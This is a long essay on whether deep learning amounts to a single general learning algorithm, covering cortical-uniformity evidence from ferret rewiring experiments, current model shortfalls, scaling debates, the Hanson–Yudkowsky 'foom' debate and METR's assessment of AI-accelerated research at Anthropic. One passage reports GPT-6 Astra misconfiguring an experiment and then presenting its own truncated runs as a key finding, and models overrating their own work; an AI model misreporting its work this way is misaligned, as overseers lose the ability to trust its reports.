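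The best-supported part of the hypothesis is therefore that different networks represent the same things as similar. This gives some reason to think that training methods affect which similarities a network learns less than the variety of methods suggests. It is not evidence that the networks can do the same tasks. A vision model may place photographs of wolves near photographs of dogs, and a language model may do the same with descriptions of them, but only the language model can write a letter.

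### Where current models fall short

Models that do well on a wide range of benchmarks are not yet reliable at ordinary professional work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 met 82% of the requirements on average and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. However, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts, and they rated their own output above better work by people.

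In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. OpenAI reports that the same model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended tasks that required judgement. They dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

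AI agents also fall short on most projects in other tests of complete jobs, though some of these tests show rapid progress. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent completes a real freelance project at least as well as a paid professional. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark came out, though the newer models also had better supporting software. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reported in June 2026 that Fable 5 led all models on projects that would take people several weeks, but satisfied every criterion on only 3% of tasks. Strong models typically met the obvious requirements but missed details that they could have found only by combining several documents.

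Deep learning systems are also weak at originality. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes a 12-week experiment in which 936 AI agents each produced a study, mostly about AI. In a blind comparison, their papers scored higher than recent human ones for rigour and clarity. But only 20% introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers.

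### Learning after deployment and learning from little data

Unlike a person, a language model generally would not pick up many of Epoch's standards by working there for a month, because its developer stops changing its weights before releasing it. What it learns from a conversation is lost afterwards unless software saves notes and adds them to later inputs. Developers also use the input to give models standing instructions, which run to 950,000 characters for Fable 5.2, according to a copy that thezvi cites.

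Developers can update a network's weights during use, but all its abilities depend on the same weights, so a gradient step that improves one may harm another. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. Olmo 3's loss of chat ability during reinforcement learning was a mild case. Mixing old examples with new ones can limit the damage, but it makes each update more like another training run than like learning during use. DreamerV3 learns continuously while it acts, though each copy has only one task to learn. Researchers disagree about whether a solution requires a new architecture.

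Training also takes far more data than people need. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, and Olmo 3's pretraining text was tens of thousands of times longer. Experienced Minecraft players find a diamond in about 20 minutes. DreamerV3 trained for 100 million steps, which Hafner and colleagues equate with about 100 days of play, although the step rate they give implies about 58. Neither comparison is quite fair, because a language model learns many languages and more facts than any person knows, and the Minecraft players understood digging and tools before they ever played. Larger versions of DreamerV3 needed less experience, so the gap may narrow as models get larger.

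Once trained, a model can learn some new tasks from few examples. Garg's transformer needed only about 20 examples to learn a function with 20 unknowns, which is normally the minimum for any method, and GPT-6 Astra was as efficient as people in unfamiliar games. Yet when Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphic style and asked for a matching chart, it produced one too cluttered to communicate its point. An Epoch designer given the same assignment made a clean, simple one.

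## Whether the brain runs one learning algorithm

People use the same brain to see, talk, plan and ride a bicycle. If the brain used a single learning algorithm, a general algorithm of the kind Altman describes would already exist in nature.

The hypothesis usually concerns the neocortex, or cortex for short, the folded outer sheet of the brain that people need for perception, language and reasoning. The visual cortex processes sight, the auditory cortex processes sound, and the prefrontal cortex is important for planning. These areas might learn in different ways, or they might apply one procedure to different data.

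### From Mountcastle to Ng

In 1978 the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle pointed out that the areas of the cortex have much the same layers, cell types and connections. The differences can be so subtle that trained anatomists disagree about them. He proposed that all areas carry out the same basic operation, and that an area handles vision or movement because of its connections to the rest of the nervous system.

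Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot, brought the idea to a wide audience in *On Intelligence* (2004), written with Sandra Blakeslee. He argued that the whole cortex learns nested patterns, such as notes within melodies or letters within words, and uses them to predict what comes next. In a related theory called predictive coding, each level of the cortex sends predictions to the level below, which sends back the errors. Nobody has established that the whole cortex works this way. Marcus, Marblestone and Dean noted in *The atoms of neural computation* (2014) that, nearly four decades after the original proposal, researchers still did not agree whether a standard cortical circuit exists.

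Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, made the hypothesis popular among AI researchers. The Dish's *Algorithm Intelligence* (2013) quotes a magazine profile in which he recalls the earlier belief that engineers would have to build thousands of separate modules, one for language, another for speech and so on. A single algorithm would make the task much less daunting. Ng has told his students that the idea helps keep alive his hope of general AI. He says only that much of intelligence may be due to "one or a small handful of learning algorithms", and he adds that nobody knows what they are.

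Some of Ng's examples are weak evidence for a single learning algorithm. A camera can send a picture to a grid of electrodes on a blind person's tongue, and the person learns to make out objects. A belt that always buzzes on its north side gives people a sense of direction. Both devices show that the brain can interpret unfamiliar signals, but the signals enter through the ordinary sense of touch. A better test would send the signals to a brain area that normally handles something else.

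### The ferret experiments

Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT ran that test on ferrets. Signals from the eyes normally reach the visual cortex through one part of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and signals from the ears reach the auditory cortex through another. One day after the ferrets were born, the researchers removed a midbrain region where many nerve fibres from the eyes usually end, and cut off the auditory thalamus from its normal input. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed visual signals to the auditory cortex along its existing connections.

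The auditory cortex normally contains a one-dimensional map of sound frequencies, from low to high. In the rewired animals, Roe, Pallas and colleagues found a two-dimensional map of the retina there instead (*A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*, 1990). They later compared single neurons in the rewired auditory cortex with neurons in a normal visual cortex (*Visual projections routed to the auditory pathway in ferrets*, 1992). The rewired neurons responded more weakly and to larger parts of the scene, but they were about as selective for the angle of an edge and its direction of movement.

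Neurons in the visual cortex also form an orderly map, in which neighbours usually prefer edges at similar angles. All the angles meet at certain points, called pinwheel centres. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (2000), Sharma, Angelucci and Sur looked for such a map in the auditory cortex and injected a tracer to show which cells were connected to a given spot.

| | Normal visual cortex | Rewired auditory cortex | Normal auditory cortex |
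|---|---|---|---|
| Pinwheel centres per square millimetre | 4.5 | 1.1 | No visual map detected |
| Sharpness of tuning to edge angles | High | About the same | Not applicable |
| Patches of connected cells per injection | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Size of the patches | Smallest | Intermediate | Largest |

The rewired cortex had therefore become partly visual in its structure, even though the researchers had changed only its input.

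Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur tested whether the ferrets could see with this cortex. They rewired only one side of the brain, so light on one side of the animal reached the normal visual cortex and light on the other side reached the auditory cortex. They then trained the ferrets to go one way for a sound and the other way for a light on the normal side (Mind Hacks, *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard*, 2006). When a light appeared on the rewired side, the ferrets went the way they had learned for light. Makin and Krakauer's *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023) reports that destroying the usual visual part of the thalamus on the rewired side made little difference, but destroying the rewired auditory cortex abolished the response to light.

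The ferrets could also tell coarse stripes from finer ones, although their vision was less sharp than normal. Michael Nielsen cautions in *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* that the tests covered only very basic aspects of sight. Sur told Reuters, in remarks quoted by Bioprocess Online (2000), that other areas could take over from a lost visual cortex "in principle, but not in practice".

These animals' poor eyesight may be due to the visual input their auditory cortex received rather than to the cortex itself. According to Sharma and colleagues, most of that input came from a different class of retinal cell from the ones that supply the normal visual cortex. The two areas' similar tuning does not prove that they learn by the same procedure. Several quite different artificial learning algorithms also produce edge detectors when trained on images, so the similarity may be due more to the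 images than to the algorithm. The experiments show that whatever procedure the auditory cortex uses also works fairly well on visual data.

The rewiring experiments also involved only areas that handle raw sensory input. Frost and Metin (1985) had earlier routed visual signals into the touch system, which is also sensory, in *Induction of functional retinal projections to the somatosensory system*. In their *Frequently Asked Questions* about the *Science* article, Marcus and his co-authors say that nobody seemed to have published a case of successfully routing vision into a very different area, such as the prefrontal cortex. They add that the growing fibres followed chemical signals that the visual and auditory areas share, and that the rewired cortex kept some of its original properties.

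### How much the genome can specify

Nielsen approaches the question through the genome, which has to contain the instructions for building a brain. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million base pairs, each of which can be one of four chemical letters and so carries two bits. Nobody knows how many of the differences affect the brain, and Nielsen assumes half for the sake of argument:

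125 million base pairs × 2 bits × ½ = 125 million bits

He compares this to 25 million words of English, or about 30 copies of the King James Bible. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons. Describing each one roughly with ten numbers would take about 7 × 10^16 bits in total, more than half a billion times as much.

The argument doesn't depend on the assumption about chimpanzees. The whole human genome has about three billion base pairs, or six billion bits, which is about 12 million times too small to list the brain's connections. So genes can't specify the strength of each connection individually. They have to provide general rules for growth and learning, and experience can supply much of the detail.

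But the calculation does not show how much of the detail is learned. The figure of 7 × 10^16 bits is the length of a full list of connections, not the length of the shortest program that could produce it. Even without learning, a short growth rule repeated many times could create a large amount of regular wiring, and chance could determine much of the rest.

The estimate also doesn't show that the brain's algorithm is short. A thousand-line program, at 40 characters a line, takes up about 320,000 bits, so Nielsen's 125 million bits could hold almost 400 such programs, or a single elaborate algorithm. Nielsen doubts that anyone will write an artificial intelligence in a thousand lines. He hopes for a simple algorithm mainly because he thinks optimistic ideas lead to more productive research, which is a reason to look for one but not evidence that it exists.

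Nielsen's estimate is also hard to reconcile with the ferret experiments. If ferrets and people share a cortical algorithm, chimpanzees presumably have it too, and its instructions should be in the DNA that all three species share. The genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees would then be a poor guide to the algorithm's length. Nielsen considers whether human brains are only a minor upgrade to chimpanzee brains, but he guesses that the most interesting principles lie in the differences.

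### The case for many specialised parts

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought the search for a single principle was mistaken. In *The Society of Mind* he described intelligence as the work of many simple and very different processes, which he called agents. He wrote that the power of intelligence comes from "our vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle". He later cited anatomy as support, noting that the brain has hundreds of regions with different structures, many of which contribute to different mental activities.

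Nielsen replies that different structures can still result from common principles, just as gravity explains the motions of both comets and planets. This is possible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, because almost any difference between two brain regions could result from some deeper rule.

Marcus and colleagues offer more specific evidence that areas of the cortex differ. Neurons of one common type receive signals at small outgrowths called spines, and they have up to 23 times as many spines in the prefrontal cortex as in the primary visual cortex. In the motor cortex, most local connections run from upper layers to deeper ones, whereas sensory areas have prominent connections running upwards. The mix of inhibitory neurons and the activity of many genes also differ between areas.

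Marcus and his co-authors suggest that the cortex contains a set of basic operations, rather like the instructions built into a computer chip. They list ten candidates, which they call a preliminary guess, including recognising patterns, holding information in working memory, putting events in order and making decisions. Another is variable binding, temporarily linking a role to whatever fills it. To understand "the dog chased the cat", the brain has to link "dog" to the role of chaser, and it must be able to reverse the roles if the next sentence is "the cat chased the dog". In one proposed mechanism, activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex works like an address, indicating which other part should store or release information.

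Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, went through all ten tasks in *Gary Marcus vs Cortical Uniformity* (2020) and argued that one algorithm could account for them. He proposed that the cortex builds small predictive models and combines them into larger ones. It can combine models for "purple" and "jar" into a model for "purple jar", and it can combine a noun and a verb in a sentence the same way. Byrnes thinks that areas differ mainly in the algorithm's settings and in a rough wiring plan set by genes. He later warned that the post contains mistakes from early in his study of neuroscience, and he never showed that his algorithm could perform the ten tasks.

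The disagreement is partly about how much two procedures can differ and still be the same algorithm, a question that is also hard to settle for optimisers and sorting methods. Byrnes would treat a difference in neuron density as a setting, while Marcus and his co-authors would take the many differences together as signs of different computations. A direct test would connect visual cortex to the motor nerves and measure how well it learned to control movement. Byrnes expects it would work, but not quite as well as motor cortex.

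One argument in the 2014 article is now out of date. Marcus and his co-authors doubted that the cortex is uniform partly because uniform deep networks had made little progress in reasoning and language. Transformers have since become good at both, although they repeat layers of nearly the same design. Training gives these layers different weights and functions. A uniform design can evidently support many different skills, though this does not show that the cortex is uniform.

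### Can one area take over another's job?

Makin and Krakauer question much of the evidence that the cortex can reorganise itself. They say an area has reorganised only if it receives a new kind of input, performs a computation it does not normally perform, and uses the result to guide behaviour. The ferrets' auditory cortex received a new kind of input, and its map of edge angles looked like a new computation. But the behavioural test only required the animals to detect a light, which does not depend on that map, so the auditory cortex might have applied its ordinary method of detecting signals to a new source.

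This objection is reasonable, but it doesn't account for the ferrets' ability to tell stripes of different widths apart. Similarly rewired hamsters could also learn to distinguish visual patterns without the normal pathway to the visual cortex. A generic signal detector probably couldn't do either task.

Makin and Krakauer are more persuasive about natural cases. The visual cortex of blind people becomes active when they read Braille, and many researchers took this as a sign that it had switched to touch. But much of this activity is in higher visual areas that also respond to touch or sound in sighted people. One of these areas responds to body parts in both groups, through sight in sighted people and touch in blind people. Children born with dense cataracts could see some things as soon as surgeons removed the cataracts, even at the age of 12. They were also fooled by a familiar visual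 illusion. This would be surprising if other functions had taken over their visual cortex.

Experiments on cats born deaf give a similar result. These cats are unusually good at locating things at the edge of their vision. When researchers cooled the part of the auditory cortex that normally locates sounds, which temporarily switched it off, the advantage disappeared. Cooling the primary auditory cortex made no difference. In the deaf cats, the area that normally locates sounds was still used to locate things, but by sight.

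Newer work also suggests that blindness strengthens existing connections. *Pathways of Cross-Modal Access to the Visual Cortex in Late Blindness* (2026) measured how quickly sounds reach different parts of the brain in people who lost their sight later in life. The auditory cortex responded after 38 milliseconds and the visual cortex after about 50, which suggests a direct connection between them. Earlier modelling had found evidence for a weaker form of the same connection in sighted people. *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* (2009) reports that 15 to 20% of neurons in the primary auditory areas of normal ferrets are sensitive to visual input.

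These findings are strong evidence against the idea that any patch of cortex can do anything. They are weaker evidence against a common learning procedure, because Mountcastle also thought that an area's job depends on its connections, which genes largely specify. An area that sends signals to the circuits that turn a cat's head might learn to locate things whichever sense supplied the data. Makin and Krakauer themselves attribute the ferret results to the similar basic architecture of the auditory and visual areas. That similarity is a limited form of uniformity, and probably the form with the best support.

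### Innate structure and learning outside the cortex

Even a uniform cortex would start with some built-in structure. A foal can walk and follow its mother within hours of birth, too soon to have learned this by trial and error. Makin and Krakauer cite an experiment in which fish developed working visual circuits without any of the usual neural activity. Nielsen mentions behaviours found in every human culture, such as music, dance and the use of pronouns, though a shared way of learning and similar experiences might explain some of these.

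The timing of experience also matters. In *Premature vision drives aberrant development of response properties in primary visual cortex*, Griswold and Van Hooser report that opening ferrets' eyes too early caused lasting abnormalities in the visual cortex. Neurons responded to an unusually broad range of speeds and were more active without any stimulus. Learning in the cortex apparently depends on both the data and a biological schedule for when the data should arrive.

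The cortex also contains less than a fifth of the brain's neurons. Most of the rest are in the cerebellum, which helps make movements accurate. The hippocampus is essential for forming new memories of events, and the thalamus helps route signals between cortical areas. The basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex, help select actions and learn from rewards. Even Byrnes, who defends a common cortical algorithm, assigns reinforcement learning to the basal ganglia. In his account, they learn which patterns of cortical activity tend to precede a reward and then strengthen the most promising one.

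Neurons that release dopamine provide a training signal for this system. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that the activity of these neurons closely matches the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Many reinforcement learning algorithms use the same quantity. Two years later Kenji Doya proposed that the cerebellum learns from errors, the basal ganglia learn from rewards, and the cortex learns the structure of its input without needing either. His proposal is a simplification, but if it is roughly right, the brain has at least three learning procedures, which fits Ng's "small handful" better than "one".

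### From the cortex to deep learning

A uniform cortex would show that a single procedure can learn many different things, but not that deep learning is that procedure. The brain may not use backpropagation, for instance. To adjust a connection between two neurons, backpropagation requires information about the strength of connections further along, as it did for the first weight of the toy network, and no known mechanism in the brain delivers that information in the required form. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that artificial networks can learn even if errors travel back through fixed random connections. But in 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that this method and other biologically motivated ones did much worse than backpropagation on large sets of images. The brain might use a better method that nobody has discovered.

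Ng also warns against taking the name "neural network" literally, because a real neuron is much more complicated than an artificial one and still poorly understood. Artificial networks may not need that complexity, just as aeroplanes do not need feathers, but then researchers have to test what the networks can do rather than infer it from the brain.

The inference from deep learning to the brain is more convincing than the inference from the brain to deep learning. Before deep learning worked, it was reasonable to suspect that recognising faces, understanding speech and judging a position in Go required unrelated mechanisms. Networks trained by gradient descent now do all three, so it is easier to believe that the cortex learns them all in one way. The comparison has limits, however, since AlphaZero also needed a search procedure and language models needed several stages of training. If the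 brain combines a general learner with separate systems for reward and memory, it resembles these mixed systems more than a single algorithm.

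## What this means for general intelligence

People can agree about how deep learning works and still disagree by decades about when general intelligence will arrive, because they disagree about what is missing. Some think developers need only scale and refine what they have. Others expect that they will also need another way of learning, or components that are not learning networks. Another view is that the most important limits lie outside AI, in how quickly people and organisations can change.

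### Scaling what exists

Altman argued in 2024 that most of the remaining work was construction. People who agree with him often cite "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a problem. Chess researchers spent years trying to write down what strong players understand, but in 1997 a machine that relied mainly on massive search beat the world champion. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs based on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. The built-in knowledge helped at first, but only the general methods kept improving as computers got cheaper.

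Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" supports only part of Altman's argument. Sutton names search and learning as the two kinds of method that keep improving with computation, but he doesn't claim that any existing algorithm is good enough. The LSTM was also a general learning method, and the transformer surpassed it. Somebody who accepts the bitter lesson can expect another method to surpass the transformer.

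A better argument for scaling is that later models have repeatedly done things that critics said language models could not do. In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. By the following year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. In 2020 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, reported telling GPT-2 that he had left his clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet picked them up. GPT-2 answered that they were at his mother's house. Current models rarely make mistakes of this kind. In March 2022 Marcus published the article "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", but models have since solved open problems in mathematics.

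LeCun also had a mathematical argument. If each token has a probability e of taking a language model's answer off course, and no later token can bring it back, then for an answer of n tokens:

probability of a correct answer = (1 − e)^n

If each token has a 1% chance of introducing an error, a 500-token answer has a 0.7% chance of being correct. The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that mistakes are permanent. A model that writes out its steps can correct earlier mistakes, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers rewards it for doing so. If it repairs 99 of every 100 errors, the chance of a correct answer rises to 95%.

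These failed predictions are good evidence against the particular limits critics proposed. They are weaker evidence that scale removed those limits, because developers also changed their methods in the same years. For example, OpenAI's o3 scored well above GPT-4.5 on Anthropic's capability index despite a slightly worse pretraining loss, and its higher score came largely from a new stage of training.

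### A further way of learning

Sutton himself does not expect language models to lead to general intelligence. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025, he argued that they learn what a person would say in a situation, not what would happen next in the world. An animal can learn from the consequences of its actions. During pretraining, a language model's predictions change nothing outside the computer, so in his view the model has no real goal. He expects systems that learn continually from their own experience to overtake models that depend on human text.

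This objection applies more to pretraining than to the later stages of training. Developers now train models on the results of the models' own attempts, such as whether a program the model wrote passes its tests. But people still design the tests, and the model stops learning when the developer releases it.

Sutton's concern about continual learning has experimental support. In *Nature* in 2024, Dohare, Sutton and colleagues reported training one network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two categories of photographs apart. The network classified about 89% of new pictures correctly in an early task but only about 77% in the 2,000th, roughly what a linear model achieves. It had become worse at learning new tasks, which is a different problem from catastrophic forgetting, where a network loses what it learned earlier. The researchers largely prevented the decline by regularly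 giving fresh random weights to a tiny fraction of the least useful hidden units. Gradient descent alone was not enough, but the researchers kept it and made only a small addition to the training loop.

LeCun proposes a larger change. Since 2022 he has argued for machines that learn a world model, mainly from video, and plan with it. A network that predicts every pixel of the next few seconds wastes effort on things nobody can predict, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. His networks instead predict a summary:

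L = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

Here x is what the system observes now, y is what it observes later, and a is the action in between. The encoder E turns each observation into a list of numbers, and the predictor P estimates the later list from the earlier one. If E returns zeros for every observation, the loss is zero even though the network has learned nothing, so designers have to add something that keeps the lists informative. To plan, a program tries sequences of actions in the model and picks the sequence whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal.

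Researchers at Meta built such a system, V-JEPA 2, in 2025. They trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then pick up and move objects with robot arms in laboratories it had not seen in training. This is good evidence that the method works, but not that language models need it. Claude Fable 5.2 also controls robot arms, at least in simulation, and it writes software.

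LeCun's world model is still a layered network trained by gradient descent. He would change the objective and add a planning procedure, much as AlphaZero's designers added search. Altman and LeCun could both be right if Altman means that this template is sufficient and LeCun means that developers have not yet found the right objective and planning procedure to use with it.

Altman has moved towards this position. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus quotes a 2026 talk in which Altman bet that researchers would find another architecture "as big of a gain as transformers [were] to LSTMs". Marcus calls this a retreat, because 14 months earlier Altman had said that his company knew how to build artificial general intelligence. He adds that Altman did not claim to have found the architecture.

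Marcus's headline goes further than Altman, who said that a large gain was available, not that general intelligence was impossible without it. The gain would still be very large. At the sixfold annual improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, ordinary progress would take a little over three years to match the transformer's gain in the MIT reconstruction. A discovery of that size would fit in the template's architecture slot, but it would be an invention rather than construction. Altman also suggested using AI to look for it, which could affect how long the search takes.

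### Components of different kinds

Marcus thinks neural networks are only one ingredient of intelligence. In "The Next Decade in AI" (2020), he proposed hybrid systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, a large store of background knowledge, and internal models that a program can use to reason about a situation.

He illustrates what simple networks lack with the task of copying a number. Suppose a network has to return whatever four binary digits it receives, and it is trained only on even numbers, such as 0110 and 1100. Given 1111, it typically returns 1110. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the input that passes through it, and the last digit of an even number is always 0, so the weights that carry the last digit never change. The network learns only that the output ends in 0. A programmer would write "return x", which works for any number because x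 is a variable.

A designer can also fix this failure without a separate system of symbols, by making the network use the same weights for every digit. The network then learns from the 1s in other positions and copies the last digit correctly. Marcus could reply that the designer has put the rule in by hand. But convolutional networks and transformers already share weights across positions, so ordinary deep learning includes this kind of built-in knowledge.

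Marcus's best evidence today comes from working systems. AlphaZero needed a hand-written search algorithm, and language models make fewer arithmetic mistakes when they can write and run a program. In July 2025 Marcus argued that OpenAI and xAI had accidentally vindicated him with o3 and Grok 4, because both models did better when they could run code, which is a system of symbols and variables.

This argument depends on what counts as a component. An accountant with a calculator is more reliable than one without, but few people would conclude that human intelligence is a hybrid of brain and calculator. Similarly, the verifiers in Olmo 3's training helped produce a better network, but the finished model answers questions without them. However, Marcus's complaint that networks are unreliable has held up better than his forecast that deep learning would hit a wall. GPT-6 Astra can solve very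 hard mathematics problems, yet in Epoch AI's test it wrongly treated its own truncated runs as an important finding.

### Human change as the limit

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will determine how fast society changes. Two of them set out an earlier version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where "normal" includes technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They distinguish between invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review recent work, developing a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool with it is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool is diffusion.

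Medicine shows why a better algorithm may have slow effects. AI may well speed up the discovery of new drugs, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulation. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could change their procedures, because otherwise patients will not get the benefits.

Their claim is about AI's effects rather than its abilities, so it doesn't depend on how many algorithms deep learning contains. General intelligence could arrive soon and still take decades to change hospitals and courts. The obvious exception is AI research, because an AI company's engineers can use a new model the day it's built, with no outside customers to persuade and few regulators to satisfy.

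Kapoor and colleagues take that exception seriously but doubt that current agents can do the work. They see a "growing chasm" between performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

Data from Google and OpenAI give some support. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark forecasts with figures the two companies have published about their own use of AI. Models reached 80% success only on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google and, after Naam adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because benchmarks use the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert who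 knows the project might be up to ten times faster. Even so, the models are much less independent in real work than their scores suggest.

### From a number of algorithms to a date

To conclude that general intelligence is near because deep learning is one algorithm, we need at least two more premises. People must already have the right algorithm, and they must be able to afford the computation and data it requires.

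Natural selection is a simple procedure that produced general intelligence, but it took billions of years. Solomonoff induction can be written in one line, but no computer can run it. The scaling laws for language models give a less extreme example. If training computation keeps growing roughly fivefold a year, as it did in the decade before 2023, halving the reducible loss would take about four and a half years with the transformer and more than six with the LSTM. Nobody knows how many halvings general intelligence would require, or how long companies can keep increasing their budgets.

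Even if deep learning is a family of methods, that also doesn't show that general intelligence is far off. A car has thousands of parts, but that was no reason to think, before cars were invented, that they were far off. The number of methods affects the timing only if important ones are still missing, each takes a long time to find, and researchers have to find them one after another.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that ten methods are missing and that each takes two years of research. If researchers find them in sequence at a constant speed, they need 20 years. If ten teams work in parallel, they need two. And if each discovery makes the search for the next one 1.5 times as fast, the total is:

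2 · (1 + 1/1.5 + 1/1.5² + … + 1/1.5⁹) ≈ 5.9 years

The same family of methods gives all three dates. The date depends on how the speed of research changes, which can't be inferred from the number of parts.

### A few deep insights or many parts

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky debated these premises in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky expected general intelligence to depend on a small number of deep insights. He pointed out that human and chimpanzee brains have much the same structure, so a modest change in design evidently made an enormous difference. A project that found the right insights might therefore improve suddenly, and an AI that could improve its own design might leave everyone else behind, a scenario people came to call "foom".

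Hanson thought that powerful minds consist mostly of content, meaning many useful tools and pieces of knowledge. In his view, people outdid chimpanzees largely because they could pass on what they learned, so knowledge accumulated across generations. Innovation in most fields comes in many small steps, and competitors copy or buy each other's improvements. He therefore expected progress to involve the whole economy, with no single project far ahead.

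Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the subject in 2017, when AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games and quickly surpassed the programs that had used them. Yudkowsky saw this as a fairly simple design overtaking a great deal of accumulated human knowledge. Hanson replied that Go is one narrow problem, and that a simple tool can excel at such a problem even if general intelligence needs many tools.

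Later evidence supports parts of both positions. In the MIT reconstruction, two changes produced most of the gain in efficiency up to 2023, which looks more like Yudkowsky's account than Hanson's. But Google researchers published the transformer in 2017 and every major developer adopted it, so it did not give one project a lasting lead. Large language models also learn from a huge amount of human text, which is the kind of accumulated content that Hanson had in mind. In 2008, neither man gave much attention to the possibility that a simple training loop could need a great deal of content.

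Steven Byrnes, who defended the idea of a common cortical algorithm, sided with Yudkowsky in "Foom & Doom", a pair of essays from June 2025. He expects intelligence to have a fairly simple core, something like the learning procedure of the human cortex, and he thinks language models lack it. His main argument is that people invented language, science and industry without examples to imitate. He adds that no existing AI could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help.

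Byrnes believes in something close to one algorithm, but he doesn't think developers have found it yet, so he doesn't conclude that current systems will soon become generally intelligent. He expects a very fast transition once they find it. He guesses that perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate the first impressive results from superintelligence, which would leave very little time for warnings.

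Newer models make part of Byrnes's argument harder to defend. A system that proves new theorems or works out the rules of unfamiliar games is doing more than repeating human examples. But people still supply most of the problems and decide which results matter, and the AI-written studies in the Times Higher Education experiment rarely introduced a new method or concept. Byrnes can reasonably say that nobody has yet seen AI systems build a science of their own from scratch.

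### AI research that speeds itself up

The best evidence on the speed of research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's scores on its own capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, although the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

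METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the jump in progress, though Anthropic may well have kept using more compute each year. The most likely main cause is Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

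ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's understanding that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this might change. METR found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, data or computation for the next 12 months. However, its view changed several times during the assessment, and it warns that it may have missed some bottlenecks.

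The headline figure calls for caution. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Some of Anthropic's apparent acceleration may also reflect an unusually slow start. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, where Kapoor and colleagues already expect rapid progress. Outsiders can't examine the case properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

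Anthropic's employees reported much larger effects, estimating in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and a company speeds up less than its individual workers do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

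A simple formula helps to explain why faster workers may not produce equally fast progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which ideas need computers to test them:

speed of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

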